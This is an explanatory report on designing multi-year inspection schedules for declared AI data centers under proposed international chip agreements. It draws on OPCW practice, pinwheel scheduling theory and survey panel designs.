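# Multi-year inspection schedules for a changing population of AI data centers

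## Why inspections rotate, and which sites they must cover

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit what states may do with these chips. Under most of the proposals, each state would declare where its AI chips are, and inspectors would visit some of the declared data centers to check the declarations. An inspection schedule sets which data centers they visit in which year. As of December 2026, no such treaty is in force and no international inspectors visit data centers, so any account of these schedules has to rely on proposals and on experience from other fields.

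*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the simplest version of such a visit. The state reports the location of every data center that holds AI chips, counts the chips in each, and keeps a register of both. Inspectors then visit a reported data center and check that a random sample of the chips registered there is present. The main aim is to catch diversion, which means moving declared chips to an undeclared place or use. None of this needs new technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the work describes such visits as possible almost immediately, provided that states grant physical access. A schedule covers only the choice of data centers, not the choice of chips within them.

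### Why inspectors cannot go everywhere every year

Staff is the first constraint. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, reports that the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 international civil servants to enforce its convention. It also reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, or a little over two per facility. An inspectorate of the IAEA's size could therefore visit a few hundred data centers every year. A new body would probably start much smaller, and it would have trouble hiring. The paper puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

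The cost of inspections depends on the staff they require. In its entry on on-site auditing, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to verify compliance with rules on AI chips, rates physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive and hard to scale.

Intrusion may be the tightest limit on inspections, because a bigger budget does not reduce it. A data center can hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), program code and users' data, all of which companies and governments guard closely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the host state accompany inspectors at all times. These escorts protect secrets but make every visit a burden on the host. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet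 objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only thirteen years after its founding. Negotiators would quite likely cap the number of visits in the treaty itself.

### From a yearly sample to a rotation

Suppose a state has 200 declared data centers and inspectors can make 40 visits a year. If they drew 40 names at random each January, every data center would face a one-in-five chance of a visit each year, and the state could never be sure that a particular one would be skipped. But because each draw is independent of earlier ones, some data centers would be visited two or three times while others went unseen for many years. Inspectors could give only a probability that they would ever visit a given building.

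A rotation removes that doubt because inspectors visit different data centers in different years until they have been to all of them, and then start again. But the state can infer from past visits that a recently inspected data center may not be inspected again for years. Six terms describe this trade-off. In all of them, a "site" is one declared data center, treated as a single place to visit.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the illustration |
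|---|---|---|
| Site list | The current list of declared sites from which inspectors choose their visits | The list has 200 entries today and 201 once the state declares a new data center. |
| Visit quota | The number of site visits that inspectors may or can make in a year | The quota is 40. |
| Cycle | The period in which inspectors are to visit every site on the list once | At 40 visits a year, 200 sites take five years. |
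| Maximum gap | The longest time the rules allow between two visits to the same site | A site that comes first in one five-year cycle and last in the next waits almost ten years, so a limit of six years would need a rule of its own. |
| Coverage | The share of sites, or of computing capacity, that inspectors visit within a stated period | After two years of rotation inspectors have seen 80 sites, which is 40% of the sites but perhaps a very different share of the computing capacity. |
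| Inspection hazard | The chance per unit of time that inspectors visit a site next, given how long ago they last did | If inspectors follow the same order in every cycle, the hazard is zero in the four calendar years after a visit and certainty in the fifth. |

With fresh random draws the hazard in this illustration would stay at one in five a year, however recent the last visit.

### What the proposals contain on frequency

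*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are visits made on suspicion, outside any routine. Little has been written about how often routine visits should take place.

Scher and Thiergart do not specify how often inspectors should visit. They would add security cameras and perimeter controls at the declared sites if routine visits were too infrequent to catch chips being moved and used, but they do not say how infrequent that is. This gap matters because the threshold determines whether a state needs cameras at all its sites or at none.

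In the framework of Baker and colleagues, a verifier checks compliance "at a chosen frequency", and whoever sets up the regime chooses that frequency. Inspection plays a supporting role. Inspectors would trace random samples of chips from the factory to the end of their life, and would open random samples of the sealed enclosures around monitoring devices to look for tampering. The framework does not set a schedule for either task.

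Andersson Sundén and colleagues want constant remote monitoring as the main layer, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. On-site inspections would be secondary, triggered by an anomaly or a request from a member state. Inspectors would also make routine visits to "top-tier facilities", but the proposal doesn't say how often. A site below the top tier might never be visited without one of these triggers.

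Koopmanschap and Barten assume much more access. In the regime they treat as technically sufficient, inspectors at first have ongoing physical access to the chips in every monitored facility, and cameras and measuring devices track the work the chips do. The regime sets no timetable for visits and needs none, because inspectors are permanently at hand. Koopmanschap and Barten took it largely from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which states accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters.

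Continuous presence at every site would make rotation unnecessary, but it would require many inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a single Soviet factory at Votkinsk. At that rate, 100 data centers would need 3,000 inspectors. Cameras would reduce that number substantially, but inspectors would still have to visit to check them. Rotation therefore seems most useful in the wide range of cases where states have accepted visits but not a permanent presence at every site.

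### The nearest existing practice

The closest thing to these inspections today is the American end-use check, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether a sensitive export is where it should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers posted at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. The total covers every kind of controlled good, not just AI chips, and averages 25 checks per country. Staff is the constraint here too. The bureau's budget request for fiscal 2027 seeks 40 more officers abroad, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

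The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist looks for high-risk shipments, buyers or destinations and proposes a check. The bureau then notifies the foreign government, the company, or both, and arranges a date. An officer visits, collects evidence and recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable, or unverified (if the officer could not complete the check). Unlike a treaty rotation, this procedure has no cycle to complete and no date by which each buyer must have had a visit, because specialists pick transactions by risk instead of working through a list of places.

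The audit, which looked at checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, also shows how selection drifts when nobody has written down the method. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use the bureau's own targeting guidelines. One searched transactions 12 months old, another went back as far as five years, and none carried out a risk assessment. Of 676 checks, 94 (14%) ended as unverified, for reasons that can include restricted access or failure to find the business. If data center inspections failed at a similar rate, counting attempted visits would make coverage look much better than counting completed ones.

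The newest American rule on overseas data centers is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November. It restricts chip exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing remotely to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule relies on paperwork, namely licenses, companies' checks of their own customers and, for some exemptions, reports to the government.

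### The sites themselves

No state has declared its AI data centers to an international body, so nobody knows how long a site list would be. The best public substitute is a database from Epoch AI, a research group that finds large AI data centers through satellite images, building permits and company statements. It now covers 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the September figures as 86 sites and 44%. The group has been widening its search since then, so the rise from 86 to 99 doesn't measure how fast new data centers open.

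Capacity is very uneven across these sites. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while the smallest draw less than 50 megawatts. Inspecting the five largest by power would cover 5% of the 99 tracked sites but about 28% of their power. Measured coverage therefore depends heavily on whether it counts sites or computing capacity.

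Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This could make access easier to negotiate, since a handful of companies would host most of the visits. But these companies often rent capacity to AI developers, in many cases on secret terms, and an inspector at a rented site might see material that belongs to the tenant.

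The population also changes quickly enough to upset a plan made several years ahead. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a site that did not exist when the illustration's five-year cycle began could be running before the cycle was half over. Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and since August 2024 the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Over two years, these rates would multiply the power record by about five and the computing record by about eleven. A schedule that gave the biggest sites special treatment would need a new definition of "big" almost every year.

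The sites Epoch AI tracks may differ from those a state would declare under a treaty, and either list could include sites the other lacks. Epoch AI compiles its list from outside, concentrates on the United States and on large sites, mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and includes some still under construction. By its own account, it misses obscure sites and many below 100 megawatts. A treaty list would come from the state, would follow the treaty's definition, and could leave out whatever the state chose to hide. Rotating inspections does not reveal hidden sites, which are left to intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and chip tracking. The definition of a single site is also open to argument. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to count buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart.

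The length of the list would depend most on the size at which a data center must be declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would confine inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks within them, to protect trade secrets. That would keep the list short. Scher and Thiergart give the main reason to doubt that a short list would be enough, which is that developers are learning to spread one training run over many locations. A state that wanted to evade a limit could use 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30% more, a government could afford it. The objection is strongest against an agreement that bans large training runs, because a ban gives violators a reason to scatter them. If large runs remain legal, they will probably stay in a few large data centers.

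A data center with 5,000 H100 chips needs only about 6 megawatts, far less than most of the data centers Epoch AI tracks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of them were in clusters of 5,000, there would be about 4,000 sites. The true number of sites at a 5,000-chip threshold would be lower because giant campuses hold so many of the chips, but it could still be many hundreds. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as the threshold falls.

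## How many visits a year a coverage guarantee needs

Suppose for now that the site list does not change, so that the state in the illustration keeps its 200 sites and the inspectors keep their 40 visits a year. If inspectors draw 40 names afresh each year, any one site escapes a given draw with probability 1 − 40/200, which is 0.8. Each draw is independent of the others, so the chance of escaping several in a row is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each year. With N sites, n visits a year and t years, the formula is:

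Chance that a site is still unvisited = (1 − n/N)^t

The expected number of missed sites is this chance multiplied by N. A rotation misses N − nt sites after t years, so it has covered every site after N/n years, which is five years in the illustration.

| Years | Sites still unvisited, fresh draws | Sites still unvisited, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 128 | 120 |
| 3 | 102 | 80 |
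| 4 | 82 | 40 |
| 5 | 66 | 0 |
| 10 | 21 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |

The two methods hardly differ in the first two years, because a fresh draw has few visited sites to hit again. By the end of the fifth year inspectors have made 200 visits under either method, enough for one per site, but with fresh draws about 66 sites have had no visit, 82 have had one, and 52 have had two or more. Under fresh draws, the chance that inspectors have seen every site is still only about one in ten after 20 years, and it takes 26 years to exceed one half.

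With fresh draws, the quota would have to rise to 131 visits a year to bring the expected number of unseen sites below one within five years. That is more than three times what a rotation needs. On the same quota as a rotation, a treaty that relies on fresh draws can promise only that inspectors will see about two-thirds of the sites in five years, and it would have to switch to a rotation to promise that they will see all of them.

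The quota in these calculations has to be the number of completed visits. Of the American end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus, 14% ended without a verdict. At that rate, 40 attempted visits a year would produce about 34 completed ones, and the five-year cycle would run well into a sixth year. Finishing on time would take 47 attempts a year.

### Two guarantees that sound alike

A treaty could promise that inspectors will visit every site once in each five-year cycle. This would allow almost ten years between visits, because inspectors could visit a site early in one cycle and late in the next. The treaty could instead promise that no site will go more than five years between visits.

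Waits that long would be rare. If inspectors shuffled the order at random for each new cycle, the average wait would still be five years, but half of the 200 sites would wait longer than that, and about 16 would wait more than eight years.

What the stricter promise costs depends on how much freedom inspectors want over timing:

- If they repeat the same order on the same dates in every cycle, 40 visits a year are enough, but any host with a calendar can predict the next visit.
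- If they keep each site in the same year of the cycle but choose the date freely within that year, a site they visit in January may next see them in December, almost a year late. The cycle then has to shrink to four years, which takes 50 visits a year.
- If they reshuffle the whole order for each cycle, the cycle can last only half as long as the maximum gap. That makes it two and a half years and takes 80 visits a year.

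The looser promise has the practical advantage of tolerating delay. If a flood or a dispute over access closes a site for six months, inspectors can swap its visit with one planned for later in the cycle. Under a strict maximum gap, they would break the treaty unless they had scheduled the visit at least six months before the deadline. A reasonable compromise is to promise both a five-year cycle and a maximum gap somewhat longer than five years.

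A maximum gap between visits also needs a starting date for any site that inspectors have never visited, because there is no last visit to count from. The natural choice is the day the site joins the list.

### Different gaps for different sites

So far every site has had equal priority for inspection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies, instead uses two inspection frequencies. *15 USC 7214* requires it to inspect a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 issuers (companies whose securities the public can buy), and "not less frequently than once every 3 years" if it audits 100 or fewer. The count is easy to check and update. The board's rules (*Section 4. Inspections*) use the number of issuers a firm audits in one calendar year to decide whether it faces a yearly inspection in the next.

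The same rules show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of guarantee. The statute seems to set a maximum gap of three years. The board's rule requires an inspection "at least once in every three calendar years", beginning with the three-year period after the firm's registration. If those periods are fixed blocks, the board could inspect a small firm in the first January of one block and the last December of the next, nearly six years apart. If the rule covers any three calendar years in a row, the longest wait is just under four years. A treaty could avoid the ambiguity by stating, in months, the longest time allowed between two visits.

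The board also faced a startup problem, because hundreds of smaller firms registered in 2003 and 2004, its first two years of operation. According to PCAOB's *Retention of Rule 4003(d) Relating to Inspection Frequency*, a strict three-year clock for all of them would have made the workload rise and fall every three years for as long as the board existed. The board therefore allowed itself to reschedule the first and second inspections of these firms. An AI treaty would face a much larger initial surge, since every existing data center would join the list on the same day.

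The PCAOB's frequency rule was still in force in September 2026, when *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, described it. The article also suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to be lenient with the largest audit firms. A frequency rule doesn't prevent this, because a lenient inspection counts toward the schedule as much as a thorough one.

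The argument for unequal gaps between visits to AI data centers is that a handful of giant sites hold so many of the chips that visiting those sites every year would keep a large share of total capacity recently inspected. A site with a maximum gap of g years needs 1/g visits a year on average, so the total number of visits needed each year is the sum of 1/g over all sites.

Suppose that the 200 sites of the illustration consist of 10 large ones that inspectors are to visit every year, 40 medium ones every two years and 150 small ones every five years. The load is 10 + 20 + 30, or 60 visits a year. With a quota of 40, something has to give:

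| Plan | 10 large sites | 40 medium sites | 150 small sites | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended gaps | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 60 |
| Protect large and medium sites | 1 year | 2 years | 15 years | 40 |
| Protect large sites only | 1 year | 4 years | 7.5 years | 40 |
| Lengthen every gap by half | 1.5 years | 3 years | 7.5 years | 40 |
| Same gap for all | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 40 |

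A shortfall of one-third in the quota becomes a threefold delay for the small sites if inspectors insist on protecting the other two groups.

The best plan depends on what the inspectors want to minimize. They might choose the average time since the last visit, weighted by each site's capacity. The frequency of visits should then be proportional to the square root of capacity, so a site with 100 times as many chips gets ten times as many visits. The intended gaps of one, two and five years would follow this rule if a large site had 25 times the capacity of a small one and a medium site had about six times. With those capacities, lengthening every gap by half is the best use of 40 visits.

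Inspectors might instead worry about the worst site at any moment, meaning the one with the highest product of chips and time since the last visit. Mathematicians call this problem bamboo garden trimming. Bamboo plants grow at different speeds, a gardener cuts one of them to the ground each day, and the aim is to keep the tallest plant as short as possible. *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling* (Kawamura, 2026) gives a fast algorithm that estimates the best achievable height to within a factor of 4/3. If visits didn't have to fit into a calendar, the ideal frequency would be proportional to capacity, not to its square root. With the capacities just assumed, inspectors would visit large sites about every eight months, medium ones about every two and a half years, and small ones every 16 years.

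The second measure seems closer to the problem of diversion, because a state could choose to take chips from whichever site has the most chips and has gone longest without a count. But a schedule based on it would almost abandon the small sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that developers can spread one training run over many small data centers. If a treaty bans large training runs, it probably needs to set a maximum time between visits for small sites too, regardless of the capacity figures.

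### When the visits add up but do not fit

The load tells inspectors how many visits they need on average. It does not tell them whether a calendar exists that keeps every gap.

Suppose inspectors in a small state make one visit each quarter. They must visit site A at least once in any two consecutive quarters and site B at least once in any three. The load is 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6 of the available visits, which seems to leave one visit free every 18 months. The state then declares a third site, C, with a maximum gap of 50 years. Inspectors can never visit C without breaking the guarantee for A or B. If they visit C in some quarter, they must visit A in the quarters immediately before and after, because otherwise A would go two quarters without a visit. B then goes three quarters without one.

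Lengthening one gap slightly fixes the problem. If the rules let B wait four quarters instead of three, inspectors can repeat the order A, B, A, C forever, and C gets a visit every year.

Holte, Mok and colleagues posed the general problem in 1989, in a paper on real-time computing called *The Pinwheel*. Time is divided into equal slots that each hold one task, and each task has its own period, counted in slots. The problem is to determine whether an endless schedule can perform every task at least once in any stretch of time as long as its period. The load, which this literature calls density, is the sum of 1/period over all tasks. Scheduling is impossible if the load is above 1, and it can be impossible even below 1, as it is for periods of 2, 3 and any third number, however large.

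In that example, the load falls toward 5/6 as the third number grows, but a schedule is never possible, so no load limit above 5/6 can guarantee one. Chan and Chin conjectured in 1993 that any load up to 5/6 is safe. Researchers showed early on that loads up to 1/2 are safe, and they raised that limit in steps to 0.75 by 2002. Kawamura announced a proof of the full conjecture in 2024 and published it in 2026. A schedule therefore exists whenever all periods are whole numbers and the load is at most 5/6.

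The proof rests on two facts that are also useful to a planner. A schedule that works for some period also works for any longer one. If a schedule has room for one task with period a, then q tasks with period q × a can take turns in the same slots. Working backward with these facts, Kawamura reduced the infinitely many possible cases to 25,592,972, all with periods below 22. Many of these follow from harder ones, which left 676,225, and a computer search showed that each of those has a schedule. *Finite Pinwheel Covering* (2026) notes that nobody has found a proof that doesn't need a computer.

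For an inspectorate, the theorem means that awkward gaps can raise the required quota by at most a fifth. The intended gaps in the illustration produce a load of 60 visits a year, so a quota of 72 (60 divided by 5/6) would be enough for the theorem to apply. Inspectors don't need the extra 12 visits in this case, because every gap is a whole number of years. They can reserve 10 places in each year's calendar for the large sites, 20 places that are each shared by two medium sites in alternate years, and 30 places that are each shared by five small sites in turn. This fills exactly 60 places, and each site's visits always fall at the same point in the year.

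Negotiators can get the same benefit by choosing gaps that are each a multiple of the one before, such as one, two and four years. Kawamura also gives a short proof that a rule with at most two different gaps, like the PCAOB's, always has a schedule up to a load of 1. Scheduling problems are most likely where a state has few visits and several short gaps of different lengths, as in the example with one visit each quarter.

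When the load is above 5/6, a schedule may or may not exist. Periods of 3, 4, 5 and 8 slots give a load of about 0.91, and an eight-slot schedule satisfies them all. In *Towards the 5/6-Density Conjecture of Pinwheel Scheduling* (2021), Gąsieniec, Smith and Wild describe deciding whether a schedule exists as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every list of periods. The 5/6 test takes only an addition, so a state can repeat it to check that the inspectors' plan is possible.

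In practice, the gaps between visits are rarely a whole number of slots. The theory handles fractional periods by counting visits over longer stretches, so a period of 3.5 slots means at least one visit in any four slots and at least two in any seven. *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound for Real-Period Pinwheel Scheduling* (November 2026) proves that a load of 5/6 is safe for these periods too, and limits how long the schedule runs before it repeats. *Finite Pinwheel Covering* reports that if inspectors need only a fixed number of visits to each site, as in an agreement with an end date, the safe load is higher than 5/6 and falls toward it as the number of visits grows.

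### What chemical inspectors achieve

The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the closest real-world counterpart to a long list of sites and a small quota of visits. It is also a likely model for AI inspections, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate based on the OPCW as an institution, particularly on how it involves industry.

States declare chemical plants to the OPCW in four categories. Three cover the chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, called schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. The fourth, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals but might be able to switch to more dangerous ones. The 2024 figures below come from the OPCW's annual report (2025). The last two columns are calculated by dividing these figures.

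| Category | Sites liable to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Years to see all at that rate | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 32 | 8 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 25 | 11 |

This system has unequal gaps between inspections under a tight quota, much like the second of the five plans in the table above. Inspectors visit the most sensitive plants every few years, but take decades to get through the largest category, "other chemical production facilities". They inspected 130 of these in 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). At that pace, inspecting all the facilities counted at the end of 2024 would take 34 years.

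Even 32 or 34 years is too optimistic a forecast, because the OPCW picks these plants at random instead of working through the list in order. If each year's draw ignored earlier inspections, about 37% of the 4,441 plants would still be uninspected after 32 years. The real share would be lower because the OPCW gives some previously inspected plants a smaller chance of selection. If a plant belongs to more than one category, the draw treats it as inspected once inspectors have visited it under any of them.

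A quota that counts only visits ignores differences in how much staff time each visit takes. An inspection of a Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 plant takes more than twice as much staff time as one of an ordinary plant. If large data centers were similarly demanding, the 10 yearly visits to large sites in the illustration might take as many inspector-days as 20 or 25 visits to small ones.

The OPCW saves some travel by combining inspections in one trip. It ran 54 of these combined missions in 2024, 42 of them within a single country. Three of that year's inspections of other chemical production facilities were wasted on plants that were not liable to inspection, because of mistakes in the declarations. In 108 of the year's 200 industry inspections, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. A rotation that reaches every site therefore also helps correct the site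 list, but a 32-year cycle does so very slowly.

Inspecting all the other chemical production facilities within five years would take 888 inspections a year. At the 2024 average of 8.3 inspector-days each, that is about 7,400 inspector-days, more than three times the total for all OPCW industry inspections in 2024. If an AI inspectorate visited data centers at the rate the OPCW visits ordinary plants, the state with 200 data centers would get six visits a year instead of 40. Coverage at that rate would be nearly meaningless for AI, because the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. This strengthens the case for Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal to limit routine visits to the top tier.

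The OPCW's quota has also been unreliable. The organization made 241 industry inspections in every year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The number recovered to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023, and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. From 2020 to 2025, the OPCW made 528 fewer inspections than it would have at the earlier rate, a shortfall of more than two years' work. The budget decision of the OPCW (2025) approves 210 inspections for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027. Verification spending rises by only about 3% between those two years, while the number of inspections rises by 15%, and the 2027 figures are preliminary. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the plan for the year might not be feasible, citing the security situation, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states.

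Losing this many visits would break the schedule of a rotation but not of a random selection, which sets no date by which each site must be visited. If the inspectors in the illustration lost the same share of their visits as the OPCW did in 2020 and 2021, they would make 27 visits in two years instead of 80, and a five-year cycle would finish more than a year late.

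## Assigning sites to inspection years

A quota and a cycle length determine how many sites inspectors visit each year, but not which ones. Statistical agencies have long faced a similar problem, because they survey the same population repeatedly and cannot question everyone each time. They usually divide the population into panels. For data centers, a panel is a group of sites that a planner assigns to the same inspection year.

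The designs differ mainly in how soon inspectors return to a site. The tables below use ten sites, A to J, and two visits a year, the same ratio as the 200 sites and 40 visits in the full illustration. A dot marks a visit.

### Four designs

The simplest design picks one panel and visits it every year.

| Sites | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
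| C to J | | | | | | |

Inspectors who visited the same panel of two sites, A and B, every year would notice a change at either site within a year. If they had drawn the panel at random, they could also estimate how many of the ten sites had wrong chip counts. But that estimate would be unreliable if the state knew which sites were in the panel, because it could divert chips from the other eight, which nobody would ever check. This problem doesn't arise in a survey, where people outside the panel have no reason to behave differently from people in it.

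A second design divides the whole list into separate panels and visits them in turn. This is the rotation described in earlier sections.

| Sites | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | ● | | | | | ● |
| C, D | | ● | | | | |
| E, F | | | ● | | | |
| G, H | | | | ● | | |
| I, J | | | | | ● | |

The US Forest Service runs its national forest inventory this way. Crews measure trees on permanent field plots, one panel of plots a year. The cycle length varies by region and depends on funding. In 1997, the program divided its plots in several southern states into five panels, but its funding covered only a seven- or eight-year cycle. In Colorado, crews return to each plot every 10 years, according to the Colorado State Forest Service.

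Separate panels guarantee that inspectors see every site, and no design does it in fewer visits. They are weaker at showing change, because inspectors can see how a given site has changed only after a full cycle, and each year's results come from different sites. Suppose that 20 of the 200 sites in the illustration have wrong chip counts. A random panel of 40 would contain four of them on average, but could easily contain two or six, so the estimate for the whole list could rise from 10 one year to 30 the next without any real change. The forest inventory reduces this noise by averaging the results of all panels in the latest cycle, but with five panels those results are two years old on average.

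A third design, the rotating panel, keeps each site for several rounds and then drops it. In the next table, a site normally stays for two years, and one of the two sites changes each year. Site A leaves after one visit so that the first two sites don't leave at the same time.

| Sites | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | | | | | |
| B | ● | ● | | | | |
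| C | | ● | ● | | | |
| D | | | ● | ● | | |
| E | | | | ● | ● | |
| F | | | | | ● | ● |
| G | | | | | | ● |
| H, I, J | | | | | | |

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, uses a longer version. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*, each month's sample consists of eight rotation groups, each representative of the population by itself. A group takes part for four months, pauses for eight and returns for another four, a pattern called 4-8-4. As a result, 75% of the sample stays the same from one month to the next, and 50% from one year to the next.

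The overlap helps because a household's answers this month resemble its answers last month, so much of the random error cancels out when statisticians subtract one month from the other. If n is the sample size, σ² the variance between units, P the share of units in both rounds and ρ the correlation between a unit's two answers, then for a large population:

Variance of the estimated change ≈ (2σ²/n) × (1 − Pρ)

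With a correlation of 0.9, an overlap of one half reduces the variance to 55% of what two separate samples would give, and an overlap of three quarters reduces it to about a third. A fixed panel reduces it to 10%, but would require interviewing the same households indefinitely. The 4-8-4 pattern is a compromise. It improves estimates of change, and households leave the sample permanently after eight interviews, as the Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse* explains.

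The survey uses this pattern to estimate national and state figures, so it doesn't need to reach every household. A person in the sample represents about 2,500 people on average, and only an eighth of the sample is new each month. Even if no address ever came up twice, reaching everybody would take 20,000 months, or more than 1,600 years. An inspectorate that copied the pattern would visit each site eight times. For 200 sites, that would take 1,600 visits, or 40 years at 40 visits a year. With the two-year stay in the table, inspectors would reach the last site in the ninth year, provided that no site returned before all the others had had a turn.

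The survey does offer two practical lessons. First, the whole sample can be replaced without interrupting the survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began bringing in a new set of addresses in April 2025, one rotation group a month, under a plan that ran to July 2026. Second, returning after a long absence can be harder. The Census Bureau reports that more households fail to respond in their first month and in their fifth, which follows the eight-month break. Interviewers usually visit in person in those months, and they may find nobody at home or have to establish rapport again. With separate panels and a five-year cycle, every inspection would follow a long absence.

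The fourth design splits the quota into a fixed part and a rotating part. In the small example, inspectors visit A every year and use the other visit to work through the remaining nine sites.

| Sites | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| B | ● | | | | | |
| C | | ● | | | | |
| D | | | ● | | | |
| E | | | | ● | | |
| F | | | | | ● | |
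| G | | | | | | ● |
| H, I, J | | | | | | |

Inspectors visit sites H, I and J in years seven to nine. The Current Population Survey also splits its sample of 852 areas, each a county or group of counties. It includes 506 with certainty, most of them because of their large populations, and statisticians drew the other 346 at random to represent groups of similar areas.

Planners of data center inspections would probably also reserve the fixed part for the largest sites. Inspectors would then see yearly changes where most of the chips are, but the fixed part would reveal nothing about small sites. If the fixed part in the 200-site illustration consists of the 10 large sites, the four designs compare as follows:

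| Design | Sites visited again the next year | Different sites seen after five years | Year in which the last site gets its first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel | 40 | 40 | Never |
| Separate panels | 0 | 200 | 5 |
| Rotating panel, two-year stay | 20 | 120 | 9 |
| Split, 10 fixed and 30 rotating | 10 | 160 | 7 |

Separate panels are the natural starting point for an agreement that promises full coverage. Adding yearly visits to the 10 large sites lengthens the cycle for the other sites by about 16 months, which seems reasonable when a few sites hold so much of the capacity.

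### Panels that resemble the whole list

If each panel has the same mix of sites as the whole list, inspectors can use each year's results to draw conclusions about the whole list. Drawing the panels purely at random does not ensure this mix. With 10 large sites among the 200, a random panel of 40 has about a 10% chance of containing no large site, and the chance that at least one of the five panels contains none is 46%.

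Planners can avoid this by dealing out the sites like cards:

1. Sort the list by size group, then by operator within each size group, then by region within each operator.
2. Cut the sorted list into runs of five neighboring entries.
3. Within each run, assign the five sites at random to the five panels.

If the list has 10 large, 40 medium and 150 small sites, every panel gets exactly 2 large, 8 medium and 30 small ones. An operator with 20 small sites will have between three and five of them in each panel. The balance by region is looser because region comes last in the sorting. Planners who care more about region than operator can swap the two in the sorting order.

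The forest inventory does the same with geography. *Take five*, a review of national forest inventories, describes how the Forest Service covers the country with a grid of hexagons and assigns each hexagon to one yearly panel. The hexagons in each panel form a regular grid across the whole country. The plot's position within each hexagon is random.

Panels formed by region would be cheaper, since inspectors could visit neighboring sites in one trip, as the OPCW often does. But the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 12 of the 20 sites with wrong counts are in the north and two are in each of four other regions. Inspectors who start in the north would find 12 problems in the first year and two in every later year, so compliance would seem to improve greatly even though nothing had changed. If a security crisis canceled one year's visits, inspectors would also miss an entire region,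 whereas with balanced panels they would miss a fifth of the sites in each region. The state could also predict inspections more easily, because one or two visits would reveal which region the inspectors were covering that year.

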